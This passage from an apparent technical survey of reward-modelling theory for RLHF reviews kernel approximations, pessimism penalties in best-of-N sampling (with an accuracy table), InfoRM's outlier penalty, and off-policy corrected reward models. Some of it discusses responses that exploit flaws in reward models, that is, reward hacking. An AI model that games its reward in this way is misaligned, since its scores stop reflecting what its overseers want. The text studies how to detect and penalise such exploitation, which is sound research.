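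The kernel can also be used as a substitute for training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) approximates fine-tuning by kernel regression and bounds the training error in terms of the kernel's spectrum. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) derives a closed-form kernel solution for Q-learning when the data and targets change during training. Q-learning is a method that estimates the future reward of each action.

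In St-Arnaud and colleagues' experiments on a small, deterministic grid world, the training loss jumped whenever new data arrived and quickly fell back to near zero. They also used an optimisation solver to search the kernel solution for promising states to explore. This raised the average score of one Q-learning variant from 0.74 to 1.02 and that of standard deep Q-learning from 0 to 0.10. The learner collected its own data with numerical rewards, so these experiments don't test the offline preference bounds. The researchers also didn't measure how closely a trained network follows the kernel solution.

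### Pessimism in practice

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a much simpler penalty. They trained a small network to predict the hidden states of a frozen reward model on ordinary responses from the language model. The penalty for a new response is the small network's squared prediction error, which they expected to be larger for unusual responses. The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reward model was OASST, and N went up to 512. The small network's training prompts all came from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems.

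The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy with the penalty as rising steadily with N, but their figures include a small fall from the peak. The reward model's features mattered too. With the same penalty weight, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.0% when the small network predicted those features and 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network.

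I would be cautious about counting this as support for the theory of pessimism, though.

The penalty doesn't depend on the preference labels or on how many there are, so it is not a confidence margin. Although it contains no information about which answers are right, the penalty alone did better than the reward model alone on all three test sets, and better than the combination on the two harder sets. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing typical responses. This fits an example from Yu and colleagues, in which the penalty demoted a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format. Imitation may have similarly helped the best policies in the NeuraLCB experiments.

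They also prove that the penalty helps when the true reward is linear, under fairly strong conditions. The proof concerns the small network's prediction error and does not use an effective dimension.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, make a more direct link to confidence margins. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a representation that keeps mainly the information that predicts preferences. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited flaws in the reward model were outliers in this representation. The researchers measure each response's Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance in each direction by the spread of ordinary responses, and penalise large distances during training.

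They show that this penalty is equivalent to pessimism if the reward is linear in a fixed representation, the features average zero, and the chosen and rejected responses are independent. This is because, in the linear bound, if the two responses are independent with the same spread, the covariance of their difference is twice that of a single response, so the Mahalanobis distance is proportional to the usual margin.

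Two answers to the same prompt are probably not independent. If their features have a correlation of 0.9 in some direction, their difference has only a tenth of the variance that the calculation assumes in that direction, and the correct margin is about three times as large as the calculated one. The penalty is therefore too weak in directions that mostly reflect the prompt, although those directions matter less when the learner only chooses between answers to one prompt.

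### Theories without a fixed kernel

Frozen gradients barely worked in the NeuraLCB experiments, so a theory in which features change during training might describe reward models better. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward that depends on a single hidden direction θ* of a d-dimensional Gaussian input. A two-layer network first learns that direction from samples weighted by the exponential of their reward, then fits its output layer with the first layer frozen.

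The number of samples needed to start finding θ* grows as d^max(p−1, 1), up to logarithmic factors. Here p is the reward function's "generative exponent", which measures how hard the direction is to detect after the best transformation of the labels. If p is at most 2, the number grows only in proportion to d. A kernel that treats all directions alike can't exploit the reward's dependence on a single direction. To learn a fourth-degree polynomial of one hidden direction in 1,000 dimensions, it has to account for about 42 billion independent fourth-degree terms.

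Higuchi and colleagues also bound the value of the policy that results from the fitted reward, which is more relevant than prediction error on ordinary responses. Optimising the policy more aggressively raises its potential reward but also amplifies errors in the fit, so only a limited range of settings is safe. However, they use numerical rewards with bounded noise as labels and train the first layer on a stream of fresh samples, neither of which matches a fixed log of comparisons.

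Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, do use comparisons, and they avoid the kernel by analysing the best-fitting network in a class of deep ones. With n comparisons and a reward of smoothness β on d-dimensional inputs, the regret is of order

n^(−β/((d + 2β)(3 − 2α))).

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, describes how rarely the best action is nearly tied with another. For β = 2 and d = 20, halving the regret takes about 4,000 times as much data when α is near 1 and 69 billion times as much when α = 0. It looks possible to reduce the figure for α = 0 to about 17 million by bounding the loss directly by the root-mean-square reward error. The rate is still too slow to be useful for embeddings with thousands of dimensions unless the reward has a simpler structure. The theorem also assumes a finite set of actions and an optimiser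 that finds the best fit, rather than analysing gradient descent.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume, more realistically, that no available network matches human preferences exactly. The reward model that fits best on the logged responses then generally does not fit best on the responses of a policy that has moved away from them, even with unlimited data. They therefore retrain the reward model periodically on the same log, weighting each comparison by how much more likely the current policy is to produce that pair. In summarisation and chatbot experiments, this performed better than standard training and DPO.

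The weight for a comparison is the product of the ratios for its two responses, so it can be as large as C². The error bound with these weights is proportional to the largest weight, whereas the bounds for a correctly specified reward grow only as √C. For best-of-16 sampling, the weight can reach 256. With 160,000 comparisons, 95% confidence and the earlier reward range, the simpler of the bound's two terms is then about 5.2, although the loss cannot exceed 3. If the policy did not shift, the same term would be 0.02.
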